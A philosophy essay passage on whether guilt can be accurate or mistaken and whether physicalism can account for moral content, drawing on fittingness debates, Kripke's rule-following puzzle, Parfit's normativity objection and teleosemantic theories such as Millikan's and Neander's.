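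D'Arms offers the accuracy view a more promising defence, which Mason also discusses. On this defence, the appraisal is the whole pattern of feeling, attention and motivation, not one part of the emotion, so a weaker pattern could amount to a milder appraisal. Beatrice's guilt would then misrepresent her offence as minor after all. The defence works for Beatrice's case but not for Megan's. If faint resentment represents an offence as minor, Megan's represents Anderson's outburst as less serious than it was, and ordinary people who get over old grievances would all be mistaken about the past. *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility* (Carty 2025) defends emotions against the related charge that they are too coarse to register small differences between people who are partly responsible for what they do. That doesn't help here, because Megan's case involves one offender and one offence.

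Mason concludes that an emotion is fitting only if it represents its object accurately and the balance of relevant reasons supports what it motivates a person to do. This seems the best way to accommodate both Megan and Beatrice. Guilt can still be true or false on this view, but true guilt may be too weak or too strong. The view also gives a physicalist more to explain, because a reason to make amends is at least as hard to find in a physical description of the world as wrongness is.

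### What a true belief would leave out

Pál-Wallin thinks it is a mistake to explain an emotion's fittingness by its accuracy. If resentment is fitting because the thoughts it involves are true, and someone is blameworthy because resentment toward them is fitting, then resentment seems unnecessary to the explanation. A belief, suspicion or assumption with the same content would be just as accurate. A theory that appeals to emotions should depend on something that only emotions have.

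Pál-Wallin illustrates the point with a couple, Kim and Aisha, at a party given by Kim's company. Kim hears a colleague, Saul, make a sexist remark to Aisha, but feels no anger. When Aisha complains on the way home, Kim replies that she did *judge* the remark to be offensive. Kim's judgement is accurate, but Aisha is no happier. Pál-Wallin argues that if fittingness were only accuracy, Kim would have given a complete answer.

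The case does show that people want more from each other than correct opinions. Ben would not be satisfied if Ana calmly told him that she knew she had acted wrongly. But Aisha's complaint depends heavily on the marriage. It would be much harder to criticise a stranger at the next table who heard the remark, thought it offensive and felt nothing. A defender of the True-Thoughts View can say that accuracy determines whether anger at Saul *would* fit, while loyalty determines whether Kim owed it to Aisha to feel angry.

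The redundancy objection is strongest against Rosen, who thinks that being blameworthy consists in being a fitting target of blame. Strabbing claims only that the two go together, and she studies resentment to learn when people are blameworthy. Pál-Wallin has another argument against Rosen's stronger claim, and it bears directly on the problem of guilt. On Rosen's list, resentment of Ana is accurate only if her pattern of concern was objectionable. Suppose it was objectionable because objecting to it would be fitting. On this theory, fitting means accurate, so objecting to it must accurately represent it as having some further evaluative property. The same question arises about that property, and the regress could continue forever. It ends if Ana's concern was objectionable whether or not any response to it was fitting, but then we need an explanation of why blameworthiness depends on fitting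 responses and objectionableness does not.

Rosen could accept the second alternative without much difficulty. It is plausible that "blameworthy" is partly about blame, as "frightening" is about fear, and that an act can be wrong independently of blame. But then physicalists cannot explain what makes an act wrong by saying that guilt about it would be true, because whether the guilt is true already depends on whether the act is wrong.

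In his doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement* (2025), Pál-Wallin suggests that accuracy is at most necessary, and not sufficient, for an emotion to be fitting. He holds that an emotion expresses what a person cares about, and that whether it is fitting depends partly on facts about that person. This account works better for grief than for guilt. It makes sense that a stranger need not grieve for Ben's dog, but guilt would hardly be less fitting for Ana if she cared nothing for Ben.

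### Fitting, useful and good

Whether guilt is fitting is a separate question from whether it does any good. Suppose Ana is a surgeon who has to operate the next morning, and guilt would make her hands shake. It would be better for everyone if she didn't feel guilty that night, but her guilt would still be fitting because she let Ben down. Now suppose a demon threatens to torture her unless she feels guilty about the weather. She would have a strong incentive to feel guilty, but her guilt wouldn't be fitting because she isn't responsible for the weather.

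D'Arms and Jacobson coined the term *moralistic fallacy* for the mistake of concluding that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, recounts two of their examples. A widowed parent's grief might harm the children, so the parent ought to restrain it, but it does not follow that the death is no cause for sorrow. Similarly, a racist joke may be funny even if it is wrong to laugh at it.

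Yao accepts these examples but thinks philosophers have drawn too general a lesson from them. An older way of assessing emotions morally is to consider what a virtuous person would feel. Such a person cares about the right things and therefore sees situations accurately. If a thoroughly decent person in Ana's position would feel guilty, it seems reasonable to conclude that guilt fits. This is a fair correction, though it works only because a decent person is good at noticing wrongs. It doesn't justify inferring from the benefits of guilt that guilt is true. If guilt makes people keep their promises and repair their friendships, that may explain why humans have it, but the explanation would work just as well if no guilt had ever been accurate.

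### A driver who did nothing wrong

At eighteen, Darin Strauss was driving at a safe speed when a classmate on a bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of him. He hit and killed her. The police found him not at fault, and he did not think he was, but he felt guilty for decades. Zhao uses his case, which resembles those of Meriste's blameless drivers, to argue that guilt need not include any thought of having done wrong.

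Strauss's guilt is clearly unfitting by Rosen's list. He did hit her, but he did nothing wrong, showed no objectionable concern and deserved no suffering. Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that he felt some other emotion or that he secretly saw himself as at fault, though Meriste found both replies uncharitable.

The other emotion is usually called *agent-regret*, a term from Bernard Williams. He imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who has run into the road. Anyone who saw the accident would regret it, but the driver feels a special regret at having been the one who did it. He may want to offer the parents some restitution. People will try to console him, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who was too easily consoled.

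If Strauss felt agent-regret, he made no mistake, because agent-regret involves the thought that something one did turned out terribly, and in his case that was true. Zhao objects that agent-regret hurts in the same way as guilt and prompts the same wish to make amends, so the only reason to call it a different emotion is to protect the definition of guilt. Drivers in this position also commonly call it guilt. A woman who killed a motorcyclist after a gleam of light blinded her was exasperated when friends told her it wasn't her fault. She already knew that, and felt guilty because she had taken his life.

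Agent-regret is also too narrow for some of Zhao's cases. Elvis Presley, whose twin was stillborn, believed he had caused the death by absorbing more than his share of nutrients in the womb. Another man felt guilty when a firefighter fell to his death while trying to pull him from his wrecked car. Neither caused a death through anything we would ordinarily call an action. These cases also count against Paulina Sliwa's suggestion that the lorry driver really did do wrong because he broke, though blamelessly, an obligation not to kill. Elvis and the man in the car broke no such obligation.

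The remaining option is that these people see themselves as at fault while knowing that they aren't, as the man with the sandwich sees pork as forbidden. Zhao replies that such illusions usually come from a normally reliable rule of thumb that the mind applies automatically. The rule here would have to be "if I caused it, I am to blame", which is too unreliable because we constantly cause harm without being at fault.

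That reply is weakened by a concession in Zhao's notes that people may rely on an unreliable rule when the opposite error would do them more harm. For example, we flinch at garden hoses because failing to flinch at a snake could be fatal. Someone who has just hurt a neighbour and feels no guilt may lose a friend or make an enemy, while a little unnecessary guilt does less harm, so it would not be surprising if people tended to feel guilty too readily. Strauss's guilt may therefore still have been an illusion of fault, although this is harder to believe of Elvis, who could not have been at fault before he was born.

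Zhao proposes instead that guilt represents some part of the self as implicated in a bad state of affairs. People identify with their will, so they feel guilty when they choose badly. Most also identify with what they do, even by accident, and some identify with what merely happens because of them. This would explain why only some people feel guilty in Elvis's position. On this account, Strauss's guilt could be entirely accurate. As evidence that it is, Zhao says we would find it chilling if a driver felt no guilt, perhaps because he fails to see something true about himself. But we might find him chilling just because he seems not to care. Inferring from our reaction that guilt is fitting would come close to a moralistic fallacy in reverse.

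So whether the man's feeling is accurate or mistaken depends on which theory of its content is right, and the facts of the accident won't settle that. All of these theories include some moral content. The bad outcomes in Zhao's account are *morally* bad, meaning that there is a moral reason not to bring them about, so this account is no easier for a physicalist than Meriste's.

### A crime that never happened

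Delusional guilt is easier to assess. A man with psychotic depression (severe depression with delusions or hallucinations) might be certain that he poisoned his neighbour's daughter, when the neighbour has no daughter and nobody has been poisoned. He might beg the police to arrest him, and nothing they say would change his mind.

The patient fully believes that his guilt is warranted, so it is not recalcitrant, but both the guilt and the belief are wrong. Unlike Strauss, he is mistaken about what happened. His guilt is mistaken even on theories that differ on almost everything else. It fails the first item on Rosen's list because he didn't do it. It fails on Zhao's account because there was no death for him to be implicated in, and on the attitudinal theory because there was no act to be wrong.

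Deonna and Teroni distinguish an emotion's being correct from its being justified. If a reliable friend mistakenly tells you that a relative has died, your sadness may be justified, but it is incorrect because the relative is alive. The same distinction applies to guilt. If a woman reads a convincing but forged police report that she hit a cyclist in the fog, her guilt would be justified but incorrect. The patient's guilt is neither justified nor correct. He could even have guilt that was correct but unjustified, if he felt certain for no reason that he had once ruined his brother and happened to be right.

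This is good evidence that guilt can be true or false, or at least correct or incorrect in much the way a belief can. But the evidence comes from a case where the guilt is mistaken about a nonmoral fact. The event the patient feels guilty about never happened, and the girl does not exist, so the guilt would be mistaken even if no act were ever wrong. Ana's guilt passes this factual test because she did break her promise, but it has to pass the other tests as well to be true.

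An error theorist can therefore accept that guilt is truth-apt, agree that the patient is deluded, and hold that Ana is mistaken too, because nothing has the wrongness that her guilt ascribes to her act. Fear of witches was mistaken in the same way. When villagers feared a neighbour because they thought she could kill their cattle with a curse, their fear had a clear standard, since it would have been fitting if she could. Sometimes they were also wrong about who had cursed the cattle or whether the cattle were dead. But the fear was unfitting even when they were right about both, because nobody can kill cattle with a curse.

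## Arguments that no physical state can be normative

Ana's guilt is correct only if some state of her brain is about a wrong and staying at home really was wrong. Some philosophers argue that no physical state could be correct or incorrect about anything. If they are right and Ana's mind is purely physical, her belief about kick-off time could not be correct or incorrect either. Others allow that a brain can represent kick-off times but argue that wrongness could not be a physical property. A physicalist who has answered one of these arguments still has to answer the other.

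### Addition and quaddition

The best-known argument against physical states having content comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out in detail. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that, given what you have always meant by "plus", you should have answered 5. She suggests that you have always meant *quaddition*, for which Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives this formula:

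x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

The sceptic's suggestion fits every sum you have ever done, since 20 and 30 make 50 under either rule. Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild". But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic lets you look for that fact anywhere in your past behaviour or thoughts.

The sceptic's challenge also applies if you learned a general method for adding and not a list of answers. Suppose the method is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count them all. The sceptic replies that by "count" you may have meant something that agrees with counting unless one of the heaps held 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. Any further instruction you cite can be reinterpreted in the same way. A mental picture or a feeling won't help either, because neither determines the answer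 to 68 + 57.

A physicalist will probably reply that you were disposed to say 125 even if nobody asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Kripke raises three objections to this.

The first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished hearing them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and your dispositions will fit both rules.

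Second, people make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would be correctly calculating some other function, and nobody could be consistently wrong.

Finally, a disposition concerns what you *will* say, but what you mean by "plus" determines what you *should* say. Kripke calls the relation between what you mean and what you go on to say "normative, not descriptive".

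Simon Blackburn answers the first objection by pointing out that an ordinary glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. He suggests that people may have similar dispositions to add enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With that brain you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that you therefore have the potential to be world champion.

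Jared Warren tries to solve the problem of mistakes by counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed. He requires the proportion of answers other than the sum to shrink towards zero as a person does more arithmetic. This excludes slips caused by drink or exhaustion without mentioning meaning. But someone who meant quaddition and reliably got it wrong would have the same disposition as someone who meant addition and got it right.

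David Lewis's answer seems more promising. He thought that what a person means depends partly on which candidate meanings are more natural, and that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". A quadder, unlike an adder, treats large numbers differently from small ones. This explains why nobody takes the sceptic's suggestion seriously. Boghossian objects that he sees no single notion of naturalness covering both physical properties and mathematical functions. It is also unclear how you know what you meant, since you don't seem to work it out by comparing hypotheses.

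Kripke's argument does not depend on brains being physical, although it troubles physicalists most. He doubted that any finite state could rule out a quaddition-like interpretation, and an immaterial soul would face the same problem. So either nobody means addition, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable", or people do mean it although nobody can yet explain how. A physicalist who accepts the second option has some evidence against claim 4, that a physical state can neither represent nor answer to anything non-physical. On that view, people's brains represent addition, which has infinitely many values and no location.

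Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi draw a conclusion less favorable to physicalism. Boghossian argues that because our dispositions are finite, other kinds of fact do not determine what we mean, if we mean anything definite. Hattiangadi argues that the physical facts do not determine what people's thoughts are about. If she is right, someone physically just like you could mean quaddition by "plus" when you mean addition, and physical facts do not wholly fix the mind. But a physicalist can reject this conclusion and still admit that nobody has explained meaning in physical terms. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, point out that nobody can define "pig" either, and that it would be perverse to infer from this that pigs do not exist.

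### A brain state that means "wrong"

Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the puzzle applies to all linguistic expressions. It also applies to thoughts. Suppose that a state of Ana's brain, W, occurs whenever she thinks an act is wrong, and that people around her have disapproved of every act she has classed this way. Her record is then consistent both with W meaning "wrong" and with W meaning "disapproved of".

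If W means "disapproved of", Ana's guilt is correct as long as her neighbours would frown on what she did. A physicalist could easily explain this kind of correctness, but the feeling would no longer be guilt as most people understand it.

Ana's dispositions rule out only some interpretations of W. If you describe a society in which everyone approves of slavery, she will still call slavery wrong, so W doesn't mean "disapproved of by the people there". But the sceptic can switch to "disapproved of by people brought up like Ana", which brings back the problem of mistakes. The man who feels guilty about his Cuban sandwich is reliably disposed to feel guilty about pork. If whatever sets off his guilt determined what it represents, it would represent something like "forbidden by the people who raised me". His guilt would then be accurate, and he and Smith would both be infallible. The man's calm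 judgement that pork is harmless could supply a better standard, but calm judgements can be mistaken too, as those of many slave owners were.

Lewis's answer is also less useful here, which makes the puzzle harder for guilt than for arithmetic. Quaddition is a contrived version of addition, but being disapproved of is an ordinary property that social scientists can study. Someone who thinks that W means "wrong" therefore can't dismiss "disapproved of" as an unnatural alternative.

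### Whether norms govern thought by its nature

Kripke's third objection, that meaning concerns what a person should do, resembles a broader claim that thought is normative by nature. Yoo's *The Normativity of Intentionality* traces several versions of this claim in Donald Davidson's work. If someone believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu, she should believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If she seemed to deny this, we would probably suspect that we had misunderstood her, because a belief's identity depends largely on its logical relations to other beliefs. Physicists, by contrast, don't have to find black holes rational to study them. Davidson concluded that nobody could reduce psychology to neurophysiology, though he still held that every mental event is a physical event.

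According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, Ralph Wedgwood holds that belief by its nature brings a requirement that gives a person a decisive reason for or against holding a particular belief, depending on whether it is true.

Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, defends a version that applies directly to resentment. He thinks that states such as beliefs, desires and emotions are essentially subject to rational norms. In one of his examples, a person is angry at someone but does not believe that this person has wronged him. Zangwill says we can deduce from these psychological facts alone that the angry person is irrational. Ben would be irrational in this way if he stayed angry at Ana after accepting that a lorry had hit her car.

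Zangwill thinks that these norms follow from the nature of the mental state, and that this state may be realised in the brain. A physicalist can therefore agree that minds are subject to norms by their nature. But these norms concern how a person's mental states fit together. Ben's anger would satisfy the norm for anger if he believed that Ana had wronged him, even if his belief were false. Zangwill also denies that anyone can deduce a moral conclusion from purely non-moral facts. His account can thus explain why Ben's anger would be irrational if he lacked that belief, without explaining what would make the anger correct.

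In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the claim that content is normative. They accept that contents have correctness conditions but call this fact "normatively innocent". Calling Ana's belief that the match starts at three incorrect may just classify it as false, without implying anything about what she ought to do. They also argue that a norm of truth cannot guide anyone. Suppose Ana tries to follow the rule "believe that the match starts at three only if it does". She has to decide when the match starts before she can apply the rule, and by then she already has a belief.

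They pose a further dilemma for the view that norms give thoughts their content. If following a norm requires a thought, that thought needs another norm to give it content, and so on without end. If it requires no thought, then calling it "following a norm" seems to explain nothing.

Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, replies that norms of content don't have to guide anybody. A map of Eugene, Oregon, follows no rules, but it can still be incorrect because it is supposed to match the city. This answers the objection that norms must guide someone, but a map usually gets its standard from somebody's intentions. Biological theories of content use natural selection instead to explain where the standard for brains comes from.

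David Papineau accepts that there are norms about what to believe but denies that belief has any norms of its own. In his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), he argues that truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car, and that people ought to pursue it only when it has some moral or personal value. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases.

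In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) gives the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well and is confident that he is healthy. He never gets tested, and his mistake makes no practical difference to anyone. Papineau thinks John has done nothing wrong. We can still call his belief unjustified, but Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one. If you don't care about winning and your victory would badly upset your opponent, it doesn't follow that you ought to play that move.

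Papineau's reply is a good one to the claim that physical states can't have content because content is normative. If a physicalist can explain how a belief is true or false, she can explain why people ought to have true beliefs in the same way as she explains other obligations. The reply doesn't resolve the difficulty about guilt, though, because naturalists still have to explain how moral value is possible. Papineau grants this, and adds that the nature of moral value puzzles every other philosopher too.

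### The open question

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) argues against defining goodness in natural terms. Whatever definition someone offers, it still makes sense to ask whether the things that satisfy it are good. The same applies to wrongness. If "wrong" is defined as "causing more suffering than the alternatives", a person can agree that an act caused more suffering and still ask whether it was wrong. It makes no sense to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

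The usual reply to Moore is that "Is water H2O?" was once an open question too. People who understood the word "water" still had to discover by experience that it named a chemical compound. Moore's argument may show that "wrong" and "causing more suffering" differ in meaning, but they could still name the same property. Stich and Laurence add that attempts to define words nearly always fail, even for ordinary words such as "paint", so the failure to define "wrong" is hardly evidence that wrongness is special.

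Derek Parfit thought the comparison with water and heat was misleading. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the ordinary concept of heat has a gap in it. It is roughly the concept of whatever property melts things and makes them feel hot, and physicists filled the gap by discovering that this property is the energy of moving molecules. Parfit argued that the concept of wrongness has no such gap, because "wrong" doesn't mean "whatever property has certain effects".

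Parfit's normativity objection is that natural facts are the wrong kind of fact to be normative, and could no more be normative than rivers could be sonnets. If Ana learns that driving Ben would prevent the most suffering, she has learned about the effects of driving him. It seems to be a further fact that she *ought* to drive him.

Parfit also distinguished wrongness from whatever makes an act wrong. A nail can make a tyre flat, but being flat is not the same as having a nail in it. Similarly, breaking a promise may have made Ana's act wrong without being the same thing as its wrongness. Finding the natural features that all wrong acts share would therefore not settle the dispute.

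David Enoch states the objection more bluntly, saying that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones to be natural facts. Many people share this conviction, but such convictions are not very reliable. Many people also find it absurd that a pain could be activity in cells, and a physicalist who identifies the two has already rejected that impression. She would need a reason to trust the similar impression about wrongness.

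Parfit's point about gaps may support the objection that normative facts are "just too different" from physical ones. Pain has typical causes and effects, so scientists can look for a brain state that has them too, but it is unclear what they would look for with wrongness. A naturalist can reply that wrongness also has a role, in guilt, blame and decisions about what to do. The objection therefore adds little to Parfit's point, and the dispute is about whether that role leaves out anything about wrongness.

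### Water, pain and a regress

In *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, Hambly gives another reply to naturalists who rely on the comparison with water. His example is the view that what a person ought to do is whatever maximises happiness, and that this is a discovery like the discovery that water is H2O. A reasonable person could doubt this view, and Hambly argues that the naturalist can't explain how.

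1. To explain how someone can reasonably doubt a true identity, we have to describe how she takes the world to be. A person who doubts that water is H2O imagines that the clear stuff in lakes and rivers is some other substance. She thinks of water as having one property and of H2O as having another, and she imagines a world where they come apart.
2. Someone who doubts that we ought to maximise happiness must likewise associate some property with what we ought to do, and imagine that maximising happiness lacks it.
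3. Suppose that this is a natural property, such as being what we would want ourselves to want. Then anyone who understood "ought" could work out what she ought to do just by thinking about the natural facts. But this kind of naturalist denies that understanding the word is enough.
4. Suppose instead that it is a normative property, such as being fitting to intend. The naturalist must say that it too is identical to some natural property, and a reasonable person could doubt that as well. The argument then starts again.

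Since nobody has infinitely many ways of thinking about what she ought to do, Hambly concludes that this naturalist view is false.

He adapted the argument from one about pain and C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Something can look like water without having its chemistry, but anything that feels like pain is pain. It is therefore hard to say what someone imagines when she doubts that pain is the firing of C-fibres, unless pain has a non-physical property by which she recognises it. Guilt is a little different, because an act can seem wrong without being wrong. But it would not help the naturalist to say that people think of wrongness as whatever makes them feel guilty, because the man with the sandwich knows that pork makes him feel guilty and still denies that eating it is wrong.

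The first two steps are the weakest. Hambly admits that he has not conclusively shown that every reasonable doubt requires a possible world, and he challenges his opponents to explain such doubts in another way. Ned Block describes a man who once heard about a Polish politician and a Polish composer, both called Paderewski, without realising that they were the same person. He now remembers only that each was a famous Pole of that time. He can still wonder whether they were one man or two, though he associates exactly the same properties with both.

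Hambly replies that the man must once have told the two apart by different properties. He adds that we can in any case describe the world the man has in mind, which contains two famous Poles called Paderewski. The second reply creates a problem for Hambly, because it no longer requires a property that tells the two apart, and his regress depends on one. He therefore has to maintain that doubts about properties always involve such a property, and he supports this largely with examples such as water and heat. His argument leaves this kind of naturalist with something to explain, but it does not refute her. It also doesn't apply to naturalists who think that careful reflection on the word "wrong" would reveal a natural definition.

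### A non-physical wrong and a physical mind

Even if Parfit is right that wrongness isn't physical, Ana's mind could still be physical, because the wrongness belongs to what she did and not to her brain. A non-naturalist can accept that a brain state realises Ana's guilt, that this state has only physical causes, and that wrongness depends on ordinary facts. As Zangwill notes, two acts can't differ in their normative properties unless they differ in some other way too. So if Ana's act was wrong, any act just like it in exactly similar circumstances would also be wrong.

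This position keeps claims 1 to 3 and rejects claim 4. The non-naturalist then has to explain how a brain could come to represent wrongness. Stich and Laurence sketch a popular account of how a word such as "water" gets its meaning. People apply the word to some samples, it comes to cover everything with the same underlying nature, and other speakers learn the word from them. This is possible because water affects people when they see it and drink it.

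On most non-naturalist views, wrongness has no effects. When Ana was small, adults told her that it was wrong to snatch toys. The snatching, the other child's tears and the adults' frowns all affected her, but the wrongness did not. If causes alone determine what her concept of wrongness represents, it probably represents harm or disapproval rather than wrongness.

The non-naturalist can reply that addition doesn't affect anyone either. But Ana at least has a procedure for adding, and the main alternatives to addition are contrived rules such as quaddition. Harm and disapproval are much more serious alternatives to wrongness.

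W might instead represent wrongness because of what it does. It inclines Ana to rule out an act, to feel guilty if she has done it and to resent anyone who does it to her. People in two societies could then disagree about whether slavery is wrong, because both could have a state with this role and still reach opposite verdicts. But the role consists of causes and effects in the brain, and it is not obvious why playing it should connect a state with a non-physical property. An expressivist can describe the same role without mentioning any such property. Even if W does represent wrongness, evolved creatures might be bad at detecting it, which is the concern behind evolutionary debunking arguments.

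The remaining option is to say that W represents wrongness and that nothing explains why. Kripke considered a similar answer to his puzzle, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state, and complained that it left the state "completely mysterious". A non-naturalist already believes in one basic property that the sciences don't study, so she might not mind a second. But the second property would belong to Ana's mind, whereas wrongness belongs to her act. If the physical facts don't determine what W represents, Ana's mind is not wholly physical. A non-naturalist who wants to keep a physical mind must therefore hold that the physical facts do determine it, even if nobody can say how.

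## Reductive accounts of moral emotion and of wrongness

A reductionist tries to identify the physical facts that determine what guilt represents and when it is correct. She needs to explain how a brain state can be about something and be mistaken about it, what makes a state guilt rather than fear or shame, and what wrongness is. Her answers also have to fit together. If guilt represented a threat to one's reputation, for instance, we could not determine whether Ana's guilt was correct even with a perfect physical definition of wrongness.

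### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog also snaps at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past it. It seems natural to say the frog has made a mistake.

A simple causal theory cannot explain the mistake. Suppose that a state of the frog's brain represents whatever causes it. Both flies and pellets cause the state, so it would represent "fly or pellet" and be correct in either case. Anything that caused the state would be part of what it represented, so the state could never be wrong. The view that people's dispositions determine what they mean has the same problem, as the example of Smith, who always forgets to carry, shows.

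*Teleosemantics* is an attempt to solve this problem with biological functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that most defenders take a thing's function to be what it was selected to do, whether by natural selection or by a similar process such as learning. The pineal gland's function, for example, is to secrete melatonin. A gland too damaged to secrete any still has that function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics explains a mistaken brain state by a similar mismatch between what a system was selected to do and what happens on a particular occasion.

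Its defenders disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan treats the state as a message from the visual system to the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. In her view, the message means whatever had to be true on the past occasions when snapping helped frogs survive. Food had to be in front of them, so on her account the state means that there is frog food at that place and time, and the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

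Karen Neander asks instead what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for detecting it. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The pellet is all three, so the frog has gone hungry without making a mistake. It would be mistaken if it snapped at the experimenter's hand because of brain damage, as some frogs do.

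Papineau's theory starts with desires. A desire represents the effect that natural selection favoured it for producing, so a desire for food represents getting food. A belief represents the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the person's desires. If your desire for food and a certain belief together make you go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The theory suits creatures with beliefs and desires better than it suits simpler animals such as frogs, but Papineau has since proposed a broader theory that covers both.

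The frog's evolutionary history does not settle which theory is right. The detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog's ancestors catch food and so survive to breed. Natural selection favoured the detector for all of this, so each theorist needs a reason to pick one step over the others. Daniel Dennett thinks it is harmless if there is no single right answer for frogs. The lack of one would matter more for guilt, because only some of the candidate answers have moral content.

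### What guilt might be for

When Ana stayed at home, she did something wrong, harmed a friend and risked her standing with him. Guilt might have the function of tracking any of these, and one can occur without the others.

| Case | Wrongdoing | Harm to a partner | Loss of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Ben a selfish lie that does no harm and that nobody discovers. | Yes | No | No |
| Ana hits Ben with her car through no fault of her own, and everyone knows it. | No | Yes | No |
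| Ana's colleagues falsely believe that she stole from them. | No | No | Yes |

If guilt represents harm, Ana's guilt about the accident would be accurate and her guilt about the lie would be mistaken. If it represents a loss of standing, she could feel accurate guilt about a theft she didn't commit.

On an approach like Neander's, we would ask what triggers guilt. The triggers probably include other people's tears and angry faces, which are signs of harm and lost standing. But Neander's theory covers only perception, so extending it to guilt is speculative. On an approach like Millikan's, we would ask when apologies and repairs helped the people who made them. If they helped by saving useful relationships, guilt represents that such a relationship is in danger. Guilt about cheating a stranger one will never meet again would then always be mistaken.

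Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show what is odd about this kind of result. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. The mutants enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby. Yet a kimu with the mutation would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and it might never have seen a snorf. Pietroski concludes that the state represents red.

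Millikan accepts that the state represents safety from snorf and replies that a state need not represent the property that triggers it. But that reply is hard to accept for guilt. Ana is thinking about what she did to Ben, and she may never have thought that friendships are useful. A theory on which her guilt is about the benefits of Ben's friendship conflicts with nearly every first-person description of guilt.

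Natural selection may not have given guilt a function. Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt?*, argues that shame evolved to protect people's standing as partners and that guilt is more likely a product of culture. Teleosemantics could still apply to guilt, because Millikan and others hold that learning and the spread of cultural practices can create functions. *Emotions and The Social World* describes guilt as a bodily reaction to breaking a norm established by a group's practices, perhaps without anyone stating it.

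The proposal that guilt represents breaking a group's norms suits a physicalist, who can easily accept that groups have norms. It also explains why people raised in different places feel guilty about different things. But a man who hid a runaway slave in a slave-owning town might feel guilty about it, and on this proposal his guilt would be accurate, because he broke the town's norms. Unless wrongness is just breaking a group's norms, the proposal has explained how guilt could represent something other than wrongness.

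Millikan's favourite signals suggest that a state that motivates people as guilt does can also describe something. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the slap both signals danger and makes other beavers dive for cover. Sinclair, in *Metaethics, teleosemantics and the function of moral judgements*, argues that moral judgements likewise have both a descriptive side, like beliefs, and a directive side, like desires. *Communities of Judgment*, a thesis based on Millikan's theory, argues that moral judgements can describe the world even if they are motivational attitudes. Mapping Ignorance's *Teleosemantics and meta-ethics* objects that claiming an act solves a problem of cooperation is different from claiming that we ought to solve such problems. This is a good reason to doubt that the description is moral, but it doesn't show that there is no description.

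Another difficulty concerns how guilt feels. Jesse Prinz holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, and Hutto, in *Truly Enactive Emotion*, notes that Prinz relies on teleosemantics to explain what emotions are about. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* objects that this makes the pairing of feelings and values arbitrary. With a different history, the feeling Ana has that evening could have represented good luck. A reductionist can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a painful feeling is better suited than a pleasant one to making people stop and repair what they did. This explains why guilt is unpleasant, but not why its particular unpleasantness suits wrongs better than, say, dangers.

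### Swampman and the biological "ought"

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles there form an exact copy of Donald Davidson. This copy, Swampman, talks and jokes just as Davidson would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On standard versions of teleosemantics, the parts of his brain therefore have no functions, so he has no beliefs or desires. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to naturalism, which found that this implication was the main reason they didn't accept the theory.

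A swamp copy of Ana, formed on the evening after the match, would have the same tight stomach and urge to ring Ben. The copy never promised him anything, so it seems her guilt would be mistaken. A teleosemanticist has to deny that it is mistaken, because on that view her feeling is not about anything.

Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman are wrong. In 1700 people could imagine water that wasn't H2O, but no such water was possible, and they could not have discovered this from their intuitions. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory of actual thoughts, so it does not matter if merely possible creatures could think without a history. Peter Schulte objects that anyone who allows for such creatures can no longer claim to have said what thinking consists in. Other philosophers drop the requirement of a history. Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait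 has a function if performing that function would help the organism survive and reproduce. Swampman's traits would then have functions immediately, though Nanay applies his theory of content only to the states most directly involved in guiding action.

Millikan and Neander's reply is the most consistent with the theory, and intuitions about such an unlikely coincidence are weak evidence. If we accept their reply, examining Ana's brain alone could not establish what her guilt is about. This is compatible with physicalism, because her ancestors and her upbringing were physical too.

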